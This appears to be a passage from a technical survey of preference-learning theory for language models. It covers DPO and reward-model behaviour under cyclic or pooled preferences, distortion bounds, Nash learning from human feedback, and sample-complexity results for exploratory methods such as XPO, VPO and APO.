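The term $A$ measures how well the class can approximate the reward closest to the true log-odds. The lower bound also requires every true and fitted win probability to lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$.

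The proof starts by scoring each response by its average log-odds against a random response, which gives the closest reward in squared error. The remaining errors average to zero for each response, so the three errors around a triangle are uncorrelated and their mean square is $\mathcal I/3$. The second derivative of the logistic loss is at most 1/4, so these errors add at most $\mathcal I/24$ to the loss. Under the extra condition, the second derivative is at least $\delta^2$, which gives the lower bound.

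In the 70% cycle, $\mathcal I\approx1.44$ and the bounds are about 0.022 and 0.060. The actual excess is 0.055. (It is below 0.082 because a third of independently drawn pairs contain the same response twice.)

Wills and colleagues prove that $A$ goes to zero as the network's depth and width grow, while the triangle-curl term stays the same. The rate they prove is so slow that, for inputs with 4,096 dimensions, halving the bound on $A$ would require the product of depth and width to grow by a factor of about $10^{308}$. The theorem therefore doesn't help in choosing a network's size, but it does show that no increase in size removes the excess loss when the network's scores are clipped and preferences are never close to unanimous.

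### What the DPO loss is consistent for

DPO cannot be consistent for a true reward if none exists. Wills and colleagues propose a different target, contextual preference accuracy. On each comparison, a policy scores one point if its ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's is higher than the reference policy's, and half a point if the two ratios are equal.

This target matches the DPO loss because the sign of the implicit reward gap shows which way the ratio moved. Among predictors that can assign any number to a pair, every minimiser of the loss also has the highest possible accuracy, $P^*$. A calibration inequality extends this to approximate minimisers:

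$$P^*-P(f)\ \le\ \sqrt{2\,(\text{excess loss of } f)}.$$

However, DPO must predict preferences from differences of scores, and the scores that minimise its loss may not be the most accurate ones available. In the 70% cycle, the constant score that minimises the loss is 50% accurate. Ranking the responses 1, 2, 3 gets two of the three pairs right and is 57% accurate, while an unrestricted predictor reaches 70%. In the orderly example, the DPO minimiser also reaches 70%, because accuracy depends only on how the scores order the responses.

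A policy can have high accuracy even if the better responses remain unlikely. If the reference policy strongly favours the worse of two responses, even the optimal policy may still favour it, and DPO can also make both responses less likely. Either policy counts as correct on that pair as long as the ratio of the better response's probability to the worse one's is higher than under the reference policy. The size of the change does not matter, so a policy that raises every ratio by a thousandth has perfect accuracy but is almost identical to the reference policy.

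### Raters with different rewards

Pooling labels from different people can easily violate the triangle condition, even if each person follows the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose half the labellers assign rewards of 4, 2 and 0 to A, B and C, and the other half choose at random, so no labellers favour a conflicting ranking. A then beats B 69% of the time, and B beats C equally often. Given those rates, the Bradley–Terry model would require A to beat C 83% of the time, but the pooled figure is 74%.

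Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the reward MLE ranks responses by a voting rule, the Borda count, when all pairs are equally common. A response's Borda count is its average probability of beating the others. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives, for every response $a$,

$$\sum_b\sigma\big(\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)\big)=\sum_b p(a,b),$$

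where $p(a,b)$ is the pooled probability that $a$ beats $b$. The right-hand side is proportional to the Borda count, and the left-hand side is larger for responses with higher fitted rewards, so the two orders agree.

The Borda count can rank responses differently from average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information lowers utility by 0.05 for 80% of users and raises it by 1 for the other 20%. Including it raises average utility by 0.16, but responses that include it lose 80% of comparisons, so training removes it. They also prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utility from such comparisons. The two orders do agree if individual deviations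 from the average are independent and have the same well-behaved distribution for every response.

Pooling labels collected under different instructions has a similar effect. In one dataset, some labellers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, a reward model trained on both sets of labels scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on harmlessness labels. Fitting a distribution of scores for each response and ranking responses by a low percentile of it reduced the rate to 13%, with slightly lower accuracy on helpfulness.

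The fitted reward also depends on which pairs people see. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that when no reward fits, the MLE converges to the same kind of weighted projection as DPO with a small policy class. But here the weights on the pairs matter even when the reward model is unrestricted. In the 70% cycle, if response 1 makes up 80% of the sampled responses, the fit ranks response 3 first because it is usually compared with response 1 and beats it, whereas if response 2 makes up 80%, the fit ranks response 1 first.

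A good Bradley–Terry fit does not prove that a human reward exists. Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry holds exactly whenever the winner and the loser are drawn independently from two distributions $p_+$ and $p_-$, with reward $\log(p_+/p_-)$. Developers create such data when they take all the winners from a strong model and all the losers from a weak one. Whatever people think of a response, its reward is $\log5\approx1.6$ if the strong model gives it five times as often as the weak one.

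Queries with more than two responses can make pooling worse. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) considers queries with one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. Suppose 70% of people prefer GPT-4's style and choose among its three responses at random. Each GPT-4 response then wins 23% of the time and the GPT-3.5 response wins 30%. The usual multi-response model gives the GPT-3.5 response the highest reward, although it would lose 70% of pairwise comparisons with any of the GPT-4 responses.

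### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the cost of pooling by distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the learned policy, in the worst case over populations. Each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(k(u(x)-u(y)))$, where $k$ measures how sharply users distinguish responses. With unlimited data but only one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

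$$D(k)=\frac k2\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

when there are many possible responses. At $k=5$ this is about 2.5.

The proof uses a population in which each response wins every comparison with probability 1/2. At $k=5$, let 2.5% of users have utility 1 for one special response and 0 for the rest. The other users have utility 0 for the special response and 0.01 for the rest. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel because the logistic function flattens large utility gaps. The special response has an average utility of 0.025 and the others about 0.010, but no algorithm can identify the special response from the labels. Choosing another response loses only 0.015 in average utility, but distortion is a ratio, so it can be large when average utilities are close to zero.

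Without a KL limit, RLHF and DPO have a distortion above $D(k)$ but at most $D(k)^2$, or about 6.4 at $k=5$. With a limit on the divergence from the reference policy, their distortion can grow exponentially in $k$. An example with $k=10$ shows how:

| Response | Utility for 4,999 in 5,000 users | Utility for 1 in 5,000 users | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.0002 |
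| C | 1 | 0 | 0.9998 |

C beats both A and B almost every time, but B wins slightly more often against C than A does because a few users love B. If nearly all comparisons involve C, the fitted reward therefore ranks B above A. If the reference policy also almost never produces C, and the KL limit keeps C rare, the choice is effectively between A and B. RLHF then selects B, which has 1/500 of A's average utility.

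This example requires people to see C at least 21,000 times as often as A or B, while the reference policy almost never produces it. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF's distortion can be this large when the compared responses come from the reference policy. They show that the distortion can be unbounded, even for a fixed $k$, if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently.

### Representations that hide disagreement

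A reward model scores an internal representation of each response, so it must give the same score to responses with the same representation and may not capture all the disagreement in its data. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits the excess loss exactly into two parts. The embedding loss comes from merging responses that people distinguish, and the agreement cost comes from the reward's failure to match the pooled preferences over representations.

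In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle with win rates of 2/3. A representation that merges responses 1 and 3 hides the cycle, since the merged group ties with response 2 on average. The embedding loss is then 0.057 per pair of distinct responses, and the agreement cost is zero. Separating all three responses gives zero embedding loss and an agreement cost of 0.057.

The total is the same in both cases. Dong and colleagues describe a trade-off in which richer representations can raise the total, and in their experiments on ratings of jokes and sushi the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. But if a finer representation preserves every distinction made by the coarser one, every earlier reward is still available, so the lowest achievable loss cannot rise. Any increase must come from how the reward is fitted or restricted. Richer representations, like larger networks,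 still cannot remove a cycle.

### A game equilibrium as the goal

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose to give up the single reward. They train a preference model that takes two responses and predicts which one people prefer, then look for the policy

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}\ P(\pi\succ\pi'),$$

where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that a response from $\pi$ beats one from $\pi'$. This is the Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, and it wins at least half the time against any opponent. In the 70% cycle, it gives each response one third of the time. With enough data and a flexible model, the predicted win rates do not depend on how often people see each pair, so the equilibrium does not either.

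As with RLHF, developers can add a KL penalty for each player. Munos and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is then unique, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, repeatedly improves the policy against a mixture of itself and the reference policy. Assuming exact win probabilities and a separate parameter for each response, the policy's KL distance from the equilibrium after $T$ steps is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$. At $\beta=0.1$, this guarantees a distance of at most 0.1 after about 8,000 steps.

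The equilibrium also has the best possible guarantee on average utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most $D(k)$, with or without a KL limit and however people's comparisons are sampled. This is because the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average utility, which a policy with much lower utility could not do.

However, the equilibrium is generally not the optimal policy when a single reward does exist. With two responses, the penalised equilibrium is the IPO policy, which differs from the optimal one even with unlimited data. Win rates also understate large differences in quality. Suppose one policy always earns a reward of 1 and another earns 10 in 30% of cases and 0 otherwise. The first wins 51% of comparisons, so it is the equilibrium, although the second has three times the average reward.

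Narrow majorities can decide the outcome too. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. Without a penalty, the equilibrium always gives A, while RLHF prefers B because its average win rate is much higher. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, prove that if a game's payoffs get the direction of each majority right, the game selects any response that beats every other. The method is therefore robust to errors in the predicted size of a majority, but that size also has no influence on which response wins. They also prove that no smooth payoff based on pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique equilibrium whose probabilities match the proportions of human preferences, even if the Bradley–Terry model holds.

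## Sample-complexity theorems for deliberate exploration

The offline guarantees all depend on what a fixed dataset covers. A learner that can request new comparisons during training can fill gaps in that coverage, but only if it selects the right responses to compare. Most online methods sample both responses from the current policy. The theorems below, which return to the Bradley–Terry model, show when such sampling is not enough and what choosing responses more deliberately achieves.

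### A rare response that passive sampling misses

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that passive sampling can require exponentially many comparisons in $1/\beta$. Their example has one prompt and two responses, an ordinary one with reward 1/2 and a rare one with reward 1 and reference probability $e^{-1/(8\beta)}$. The policy class contains only the reference and optimal policies. The learner runs online DPO, minimising the loss over all the data after each new pair.

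With $\beta=0.01$, the rare response has a probability of about 3.7 in a million, so nearly every round compares the ordinary response with itself. Such a comparison has a loss of $\log 2$ under every policy, so the reference policy remains a minimiser. The theorem assumes that the learner keeps it, as gradient descent would, because the gradient is zero. After $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, which is about 134,000 here, there is still about a 37% chance that the rare response has never appeared. Until it appears, the policy falls short of the optimum by about 0.375. At $\beta=0.005$, the same formula gives 36 billion rounds.

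The example gets harder as $\beta$ falls because a weaker penalty makes rarer responses worth using. Always giving a response with reference probability $p$ incurs a penalty of $\beta\log(1/p)$, which in this construction is 1/8 at every $\beta$. The theorem requires $\beta$ below about 0.087, but only the ratio of rewards to $\beta$ matters, so the same failure occurs at $\beta=0.1$ with rewards of 10 and 5.

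A learner that deliberately tried the other policy in the class would need only about 175 comparisons to distinguish the rare response's 62% win rate against the ordinary one from 50%, with a 5% chance of error either way. Greedy sampling does not avoid the problem. Wu and colleagues prove that its regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, but their bound contains a factor exponential in $1/\beta$.

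### Optimism as one extra term in the DPO loss

Xie and colleagues propose exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), which repeats three steps:

1. Draw a prompt $x_t$, one response from the current policy and one response $y'_t$ from the reference policy.
2. Have a person compare them, and add the result to the data.
3. Choose the next policy by minimising the total DPO loss plus a bonus term,

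$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(h_\pi(x_i,y_{w,i})-h_\pi(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)+\alpha\log\pi(y'_i\mid x_i)\Big],$$

where $h_\pi=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the implicit reward.

The bonus term lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy already produces. To see why this amounts to optimism, take any reward $r$ with optimal policy $\pi_r$ and average its implicit reward over reference responses:

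$$-\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[h_{\pi_r}(x,y)\big]=\beta\log Z_r(x)-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the amount by which the best policy would beat the reference policy if $r$ were the true reward. Among rewards that fit the labels about equally well, XPO therefore favours the one for which this improvement is largest. The learner then either gains reward or collects comparisons that are evidence against that choice of $r$.

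As in DPO, the learner does not need to compute $Z_r(x)$, because the bonus uses only the log-probabilities of responses already drawn. The left-hand side also equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_r)$. Fisch and colleagues add a multiple of this divergence to their loss to induce pessimism, whereas XPO subtracts a multiple of it.

In the two-response example, XPO switches to the other policy after one round because the labels don't yet distinguish the two policies, so the bonus determines the choice. It then compares the rare response with the ordinary one in almost every round. Suppose the rare response had reward 0 and the class also contained the optimal policy for that case. At $\beta=0.01$, keeping the mistaken policy would add about 0.12 to the log loss per comparison and gain about $37.5\alpha$ from the bonus. The data would therefore outweigh the bonus only if $\alpha$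 were below about 0.003. In the theorem, $\alpha$ is proportional to $\beta$ and shrinks as the planned number of rounds grows.

### Coverability and the bound for XPO

The guarantee depends on coverability, which asks how well the best possible data distribution could cover the policy class:

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\min_{\mu}\ \max_{\pi,\,y}\ \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}.$$

This is the version for a single prompt. All-policy coverage fixes $\mu$ at the reference policy, while coverability allows any $\mu$. The best $\mu(y)$ is proportional to the highest probability that any policy in the class gives to $y$, and $C_{\text{cov}}$ is then the sum of those highest probabilities. In the two-response example, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at most 2, whereas all-policy coverage is about 268,000.

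Coverability never exceeds the number of responses or the number of policies, but it can still be very large. If every response has a policy in the class that always gives it, $C_{\text{cov}}$ equals the number of responses, and a learner may have to try them all. The bound is useful only when the policies overlap a lot.

Suppose the class contains the optimal policy, rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and no implicit reward exceeds $V$ in size. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the best policy that XPO produces in $T$ rounds satisfies

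$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ (V+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2T}{T}}.$$

The number of comparisons needed for suboptimality $\varepsilon$ therefore grows like $C_{\text{cov}}\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$, with no explicit factor exponential in $1/\beta$.

The proof starts from an exact identity. Let $e_\pi(y)=h_\pi(y)-r^*(y)$ be the error in the implicit reward. For any policy $\pi$,

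$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi-\log\pi^*\big]+\mathbb E_{\pi}\big[e_\pi\big]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e_\pi\big].$$

The bonus controls the first term by pushing down the log-probability of reference responses. The other two terms give the error in the reward gap between a response from $\pi$ and one from the reference policy, which is the kind of pair XPO collects. Later comparisons reveal a large error in this gap, and coverability limits how often a new policy can produce responses unlike those of all earlier policies.

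The theorem also covers tasks with many steps, as long as each action determines the next state. Such tasks include writing a response token by token, but not a conversation with an unpredictable user.

The bound applies to the number of comparisons, not to computing time. For policies that are log-linear in known features, the DPO loss is convex but the added term is concave, so their sum may have many local minima. Xie and colleagues expect the optimisation to get harder as $\beta$ shrinks, which is also when exploration matters most.

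### Two other ways to explore

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, derive almost the same loss by starting from the reward. Their method, VPO, fits the reward by maximum likelihood but adds a bonus for the value that the best policy would attain under that reward. Without a constraint, this bonus has no maximum, because adding a constant to every reward raises the value without changing the likelihood. VPO therefore requires each candidate reward to average zero under a fixed calibration policy. If the calibration policy is the reference policy, the bonus becomes the one in XPO. Reversing the sign of the bonus gives a pessimistic method for fixed data.

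VPO differs from XPO mainly in drawing both responses from the current policy, which can leave a mistaken belief untested. Suppose again that the rare response in the two-response example has reward 0. The bonus leads VPO to a policy that almost always gives the rare response, so it nearly always compares that response with itself. At $\beta=0.01$, the chance of an informative pair is about one in $10^{16}$ per round, and the policy loses about 0.625 each round. XPO avoids this because it still draws its second response from the reference policy.

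The theorem for VPO reflects this weakness. For a reward that is linear in $d$ features, with parameter vectors of length at most $C$, the regret after $T$ rounds is at most of order

$$e^{\,2C+C/\beta}\sqrt{\kappa dT},$$

where $\kappa$ is the largest ratio of the calibration policy to the reference policy. The growth with $T$ matches that of standard bandit algorithms, but with $C=1$ the exponential factor is about 160,000 at $\beta=0.1$ and $10^{44}$ at $\beta=0.01$.

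Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, separate exploration from exploitation. In each round, a main policy is simply optimal for the current reward MLE, and a second policy, the enhancer, supplies the other response in each pair. The enhancer need not be good, so the learner can choose it purely for the information it provides. If earlier data already cover the optimal policy well, the reference policy can serve as the enhancer. Otherwise, the learner picks the policy $\tilde\pi$ that maximises

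$$\big\|\bar\phi(\tilde\pi)-\bar\phi(\pi_{\text{main}})\big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}},$$

where $\bar\phi$ is a policy's average feature vector and $\Sigma$ sums the squared feature differences seen so far. This quantity is large when past comparisons say little about the reward gap between the two policies. A constraint keeps the enhancer close enough to the main policy that the comparison stays relevant.

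Such uncertainty cannot stay high for long. A standard lemma limits the number of comparisons whose uncertainty exceeds a given level by an amount that depends on $d$ but not on the number of responses. For 4,096 features, at most about 94,000 comparisons can have more than half the largest initial uncertainty. (This takes feature differences of length at most 1 and a regularisation weight of 1.)

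| Method | Pair compared | Main assumption | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Current policy and reference policy | Class contains the optimal policy | DPO with one extra term, non-convex |
| VPO | Two draws from the current policy | Reward linear in known features | DPO with one extra term, non-convex |
| Iterative scheme | Best guess and enhancer | Reward linear in known features | Exact policy optimisation and a search for the most uncertain policy |

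An exact search for an enhancer is not possible with a language model, so Xiong and colleagues approximate it by comparing responses from variants of the main policy. The theorem therefore does not directly cover the algorithm they run.

### Choosing which prompts to label

In a different setting, the candidate responses are fixed and the learner can get labels for only some of the prompts. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) show in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that choosing those prompts uniformly at random can fail.

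Their example has $N$ prompts with two responses each, and the first response is always better by $a/2$. The true parameter is $\theta^*=a\,(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}2)$. The feature difference between the first and second responses is $(1,0)$ on $N-1$ ordinary prompts and $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}2)$ on the remaining prompt. Suppose the learner labels $T$ prompts, all ordinary, and the better response wins every time. The MLE with norm at most $a$ is then $(a,0)$, which ranks the responses correctly on the ordinary prompts but incorrectly on the remaining prompt, where the fitted gap is $-a/2$.

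With $a=2\log(N-1)$, this outcome has probability at least $1-2T/N$. For $N=10{,}000$ prompts and $T=100$ labels, the policy therefore has at least a 98% chance of being wrong on the odd prompt, with a loss of about 9.2.

However, Das and colleagues measure suboptimality on the worst prompt. By the usual measure, the average over all 10,000 prompts, uniform sampling does very well, with a suboptimality of about 0.0009. The example matters if a rare prompt is important in itself, such as one about a medical emergency, or if users will ask it more often than it appears in the prompt pool.

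Their remedy, active preference optimisation (APO), searches over all prompts and pairs for the feature difference $z$ with the largest

$$\|z\|_{H^{-1}},\qquad H=\lambda I+\sum_s\sigma'\big(\langle\hat\theta,z_s\rangle\big)\,z_sz_s^\top.$$

Apart from the term $\lambda I$, the matrix $H$ is the Fisher information, so APO labels the pair whose reward gap has the widest confidence interval. In the example, if the first label goes to an ordinary prompt, the second goes to the odd one, and that single comparison almost certainly corrects the ranking.

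According to Das and colleagues, APO's loss on the worst prompt falls as $1/\sqrt T$. Its final policy is greedy, with no KL penalty, and the rewards must be linear in known features. APO also cannot find responses outside the candidate set. According to *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), later work pursues the same idea with D-optimal design, a classical method that chooses experiments to maximise the determinant of the information matrix.

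### Why the bounds grow exponentially with the reward range

The bound for XPO contains a factor of $e^{2R}$, which becomes $e^{4R}$ in the number of comparisons. Xie and colleagues regard an exponential factor as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes it instead to the choice of opponent.

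Suppose responses from the reference policy have reward 0 and two better responses have rewards 9 and 10. The two better responses beat a reference response 99.988% and 99.995% of the time. Identifying the better one from these win rates with a 5% chance of error would take about 75,000 comparisons of each against reference responses. Comparing the two directly takes about ten, because the response with reward 10 wins 73% of the time. Comparisons with the reference are less informative because the slope of the logistic function shrinks like $e^{-R}$ as the reward gap $R$ between the compared responses grows.

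Chen and colleagues therefore improve the opponent in stages. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, works as follows:

1. Use the reference policy as the first opponent.
2. For many rounds, compare a response from the current policy with one from the opponent, and refit the DPO loss with a bonus for a high predicted win rate against the opponent.
3. Make the resulting policy, a uniform mixture of those from all the rounds, the new opponent, and repeat for about $R$ stages.

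Early stages don't need to separate rewards of 9 and 10. If the opponent is far below the best response, the best response wins almost every comparison. A policy that wins nearly as often must then be ahead of the opponent by a constant amount, so each stage raises the opponent's reward. Once the opponent is good enough, win rates become informative. For a response $y$ that is at most 1 better than the opponent's response $y'$, Chen and colleagues prove

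$$r^*(y_{\text{best}})-r^*(y)\ \le\ 20R\,\big[P(y_{\text{best}}\succ y')-P(y\succ y')\big].$$

A small shortfall in win rate now implies a small shortfall in reward, with a factor of $20R$ instead of an exponential one.

The resulting number of comparisons is of order

$$\frac{d\,R^7\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Raising $R$ from 1 to 10 multiplies $R^7$ by 10 million and $e^{4R}$ by about $4\times10^{15}$. The improvement is large in theory, although a seventh power is hardly a practical budget.

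The theorem also has stronger assumptions than its headline result shows. The main version requires win probabilities to be linear in $d$ known features of the pair. A logistic function of a linear reward is not linear in the reward's own features, so $d$ may be much larger than the number of reward features. An appendix replaces linearity with a general complexity measure. The theorem measures suboptimality without the KL penalty and requires $\beta$ to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt T$. It also requires the best policy to have a bounded KL divergence from the reference policy. This condition is mild, since a policy that always gives a response with reference probability one in a million has a divergence of about 14.

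Xie et al. and Chen et al. seem to disagree about whether the second response should come from the reference policy. Xie et al. want a fixed policy to generate it, because two draws from the current policy may never test a mistaken belief. Chen et al. object that the labels are uninformative if the fixed policy is weak. Updating that policy in stages meets both concerns, since it stays fixed long enough to test the current policy and then improves.

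### What the base model must already be able to produce

These theorems bound the number of comparisons needed, assuming that the learner can solve each optimisation problem exactly. Solving it was easy in the two-response example because the policy class contained a policy that produced the rare response. With a language model, the learner first has to find such a policy through training.

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) studies this computational problem for a learner that interacts with the base model by sampling from it. The paper finds that the learner doesn't need good coverage by the base model to use feedback efficiently, but that coverage sets a lower limit on running time. In the simplest case, only one response is good and it has probability $p$ under the base model, so a learner that can find responses only by sampling needs $1/p$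 draws on average to see it once.

This limit is less severe than the one for passive sampling, because the draws don't need labels. Finding a response with probability 3.7 in a million takes about 268,000 draws, which is manageable to compute but would be expensive to have people label. An algorithm can therefore use more computing and fewer labels by generating many candidates and asking people only about the informative ones. The paper gives such an algorithm, SpannerSampling, for policies that are log-linear in known features. It needs little feedback, and it runs efficiently when the base model's coverage is good.

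Neither kind of budget helps with a 100-token response whose tokens each have probability one half, because sampling that response once would take about $10^{30}$ draws. Exploring token by token could reduce this to a few draws per token, but only if the learner can judge an unfinished response. The paper proves that token-level exploration can reduce running time under additional conditions on what the model can represent.

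## Faster rates and greedy sampling under KL regularisation

XPO and the other exploration methods are guaranteed to reach suboptimality $\varepsilon$ with on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, the same rate as in bandit problems without a penalty. With a KL penalty in the objective, order $1/\varepsilon$ can be enough once $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $\beta$, because small errors in the fitted reward then have only a second-order effect on the value of the policy.

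### Suboptimality as a squared reward error

Fix a prompt and let $\Delta(y)=\hat r(y)-r^*(y)$ be the error in the fitted reward. Consider the rewards $r_s=r^*+s\Delta$, which move from the true reward at $s=0$ to the fitted one at $s=1$. Let $\pi_s$ be the KL-optimal policy for $r_s$ and $Z_s$ its normalising sum, so that $\pi_0=\pi^*$ and $\pi_1=\hat\pi$. The suboptimality of $\pi_s$ is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_s\,\|\,\pi^*)$, and the formulas for the two policies turn this into

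$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_s\,\|\,\pi^*)=s\,\mathbb E_{\pi_s}[\Delta]-\beta\log\frac{Z_s}{Z_0}.$$

Now differentiate with respect to $s$. The derivative of $\beta\log Z_s$ is $\mathbb E_{\pi_s}[\Delta]$, which cancels one of the terms from the product rule. The derivative of $\mathbb E_{\pi_s}[\Delta]$ is $\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_s}(\Delta)/\beta$. The suboptimality therefore grows at the rate $(s/\beta)\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_s}(\Delta)$, which is zero at the true reward. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives

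$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\frac1\beta\int_0^1 s\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_s}(\Delta)\,ds\ \le\ \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\max_{s}\ \mathrm{Var}_{\pi_s}(\Delta).$$

*Sharp Analysis* (Zhao et al.) proves a looser version, $\frac1\beta\mathbb E_{\tilde\pi}[\Delta^2]$, where $\tilde\pi$ is one of the policies $\pi_s$. The pessimistic KL results for fixed data rely on this inequality. In the three-response example with $\beta=1$ and C overrated by 1, the suboptimality is 0.107. The variance bound gives 0.125, and the looser version gives between 0.53 and 0.75.

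The variance also suits comparison data. It ignores any error shared by all responses to a prompt, since such an error cannot be detected from comparisons. It also equals half the mean squared error in the reward gap between two independent responses, and the reward MLE controls this error.

Without a KL penalty, small errors in the fitted reward can cause much larger losses. Suppose one response's true reward is 0.01 higher than another's, but its fitted reward is 0.01 lower. The greedy policy picks the worse response and loses 0.01. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference policy, the same error lowers the better response's probability from 0.5025 to 0.4975, and the loss is about 0.00005.

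### From squared errors to a 1/ε rate

With $n$ comparisons and a class of $N$ candidate rewards, the mean squared error of the fitted reward gaps falls like $\log N/n$. If the data represent the responses of every $\pi_s$ well, the suboptimality is at most of order $\log N/(\beta n)$, so a learner needs about $\log N/(\beta\varepsilon)$ comparisons. Earlier proofs, including the one by Song and colleagues for two-stage RLHF, bound the suboptimality by the root mean squared error instead, which gives about $\log N/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. They use the learned policy's optimality on the fitted objective but discard the amount by which it scores higher than $\pi^*$ on that objective.

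Ignoring constants and coverage, the fast rate reduces the number of comparisons required by a factor of $\beta/\varepsilon$. With $\beta=0.1$, there is no reduction at $\varepsilon=0.1$, but the fast rate requires a tenth as many comparisons at $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a hundredth as many at $\varepsilon=0.001$.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. For $\beta<1/4$ and $\varepsilon<1/256$, every algorithm needs at least a constant times

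$$\min\left(\frac{\log N}{\beta\,\varepsilon},\ \frac{\log N}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

comparisons on some problem. The hard problems have $M$ equally common prompts with two responses each. On every prompt one response is better by $c$, and the learner does not know which. There are $2^M$ possible reward functions, so $\log N$ is proportional to $M$. (The paper's proof prints the size of the class as $M$, but the theorem needs $2^M$.)

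With $n$ comparisons, each prompt gets about $n/M$, too few to identify the better response if $c$ is below about $\sqrt{M/n}$. A learner that cannot tell the responses apart can do no better than give each probability one half. When $c$ is small compared with $\beta$, this policy falls short of the optimum by about $c^2/(8\beta)$, or order $M/(\beta n)$, which gives the first term in the minimum. When $c$ is much larger than $\beta$, it falls short by about $c/2$, as it would without a penalty, which gives the second term.

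### Two rounds of labelling

The remaining difficulty is coverage, because the bound concerns responses from the policies $\pi_s$, and the learner does not know these policies in advance. The scheme in *Sharp Analysis* deals with this in two rounds:

1. Draw $m$ pairs of responses from the reference policy, have people compare them, fit a reward, and compute its KL-optimal policy $\hat\pi_0$.
2. Draw $n$ new pairs from $\hat\pi_0$, have people compare them, refit the reward to all $m+n$ comparisons, and return its KL-optimal policy.

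The first round must estimate the reward to within $\beta$ on every response, up to a constant for each prompt. No policy $\pi_s$ then makes any response more than $e^4\approx55$ times as likely as $\hat\pi_0$ does. Data from $\hat\pi_0$ therefore cover all of these policies up to a constant factor, and the second round reduces the squared error on the responses they are likely to produce.

Let $D^2$ be the largest possible ratio between the squared difference of two candidate rewards on one response and their mean squared difference on reference data, again up to a constant for each prompt. For rewards between 0 and $B$, the theorem asks for

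$$m\ \text{ of order }\ \frac{D^2e^B\log N}{\beta^2},\qquad n\ \text{ of order }\ \frac{e^B\log N}{\beta\,\varepsilon}.$$

The coverage term $D^2$ is added to the $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ term in the sample complexity instead of multiplying it. If the learner used only a fixed dataset from the reference policy, the same analysis would multiply $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ by a coverage coefficient. The scheme also suits how developers collect labels, since people label two large batches and nobody has to update the model while they label a batch.

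However, the first round is larger than the second for most practical targets. For a reward with 4,096 features, even the best possible reference policy has a $D^2$ of about 4,096. At $\beta=0.1$, ignoring constants, the second round is then larger only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.00002. Above that level, the total barely depends on $\varepsilon$, and most of the samples are used to learn every reward to within $\beta$.

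### Optimism and logarithmic regret

*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) replaces the coverage assumption with optimism. Its algorithm, KL-UCB, observes noisy rewards directly. In each round it fits a reward $\hat r$ by least squares, adds a bonus $b(x,y)$ that is large for unfamiliar responses, and samples from the KL-optimal policy for $\hat r+b$.

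The bonus depends on how much two candidate rewards can disagree about a response when they nearly agree on the data so far:

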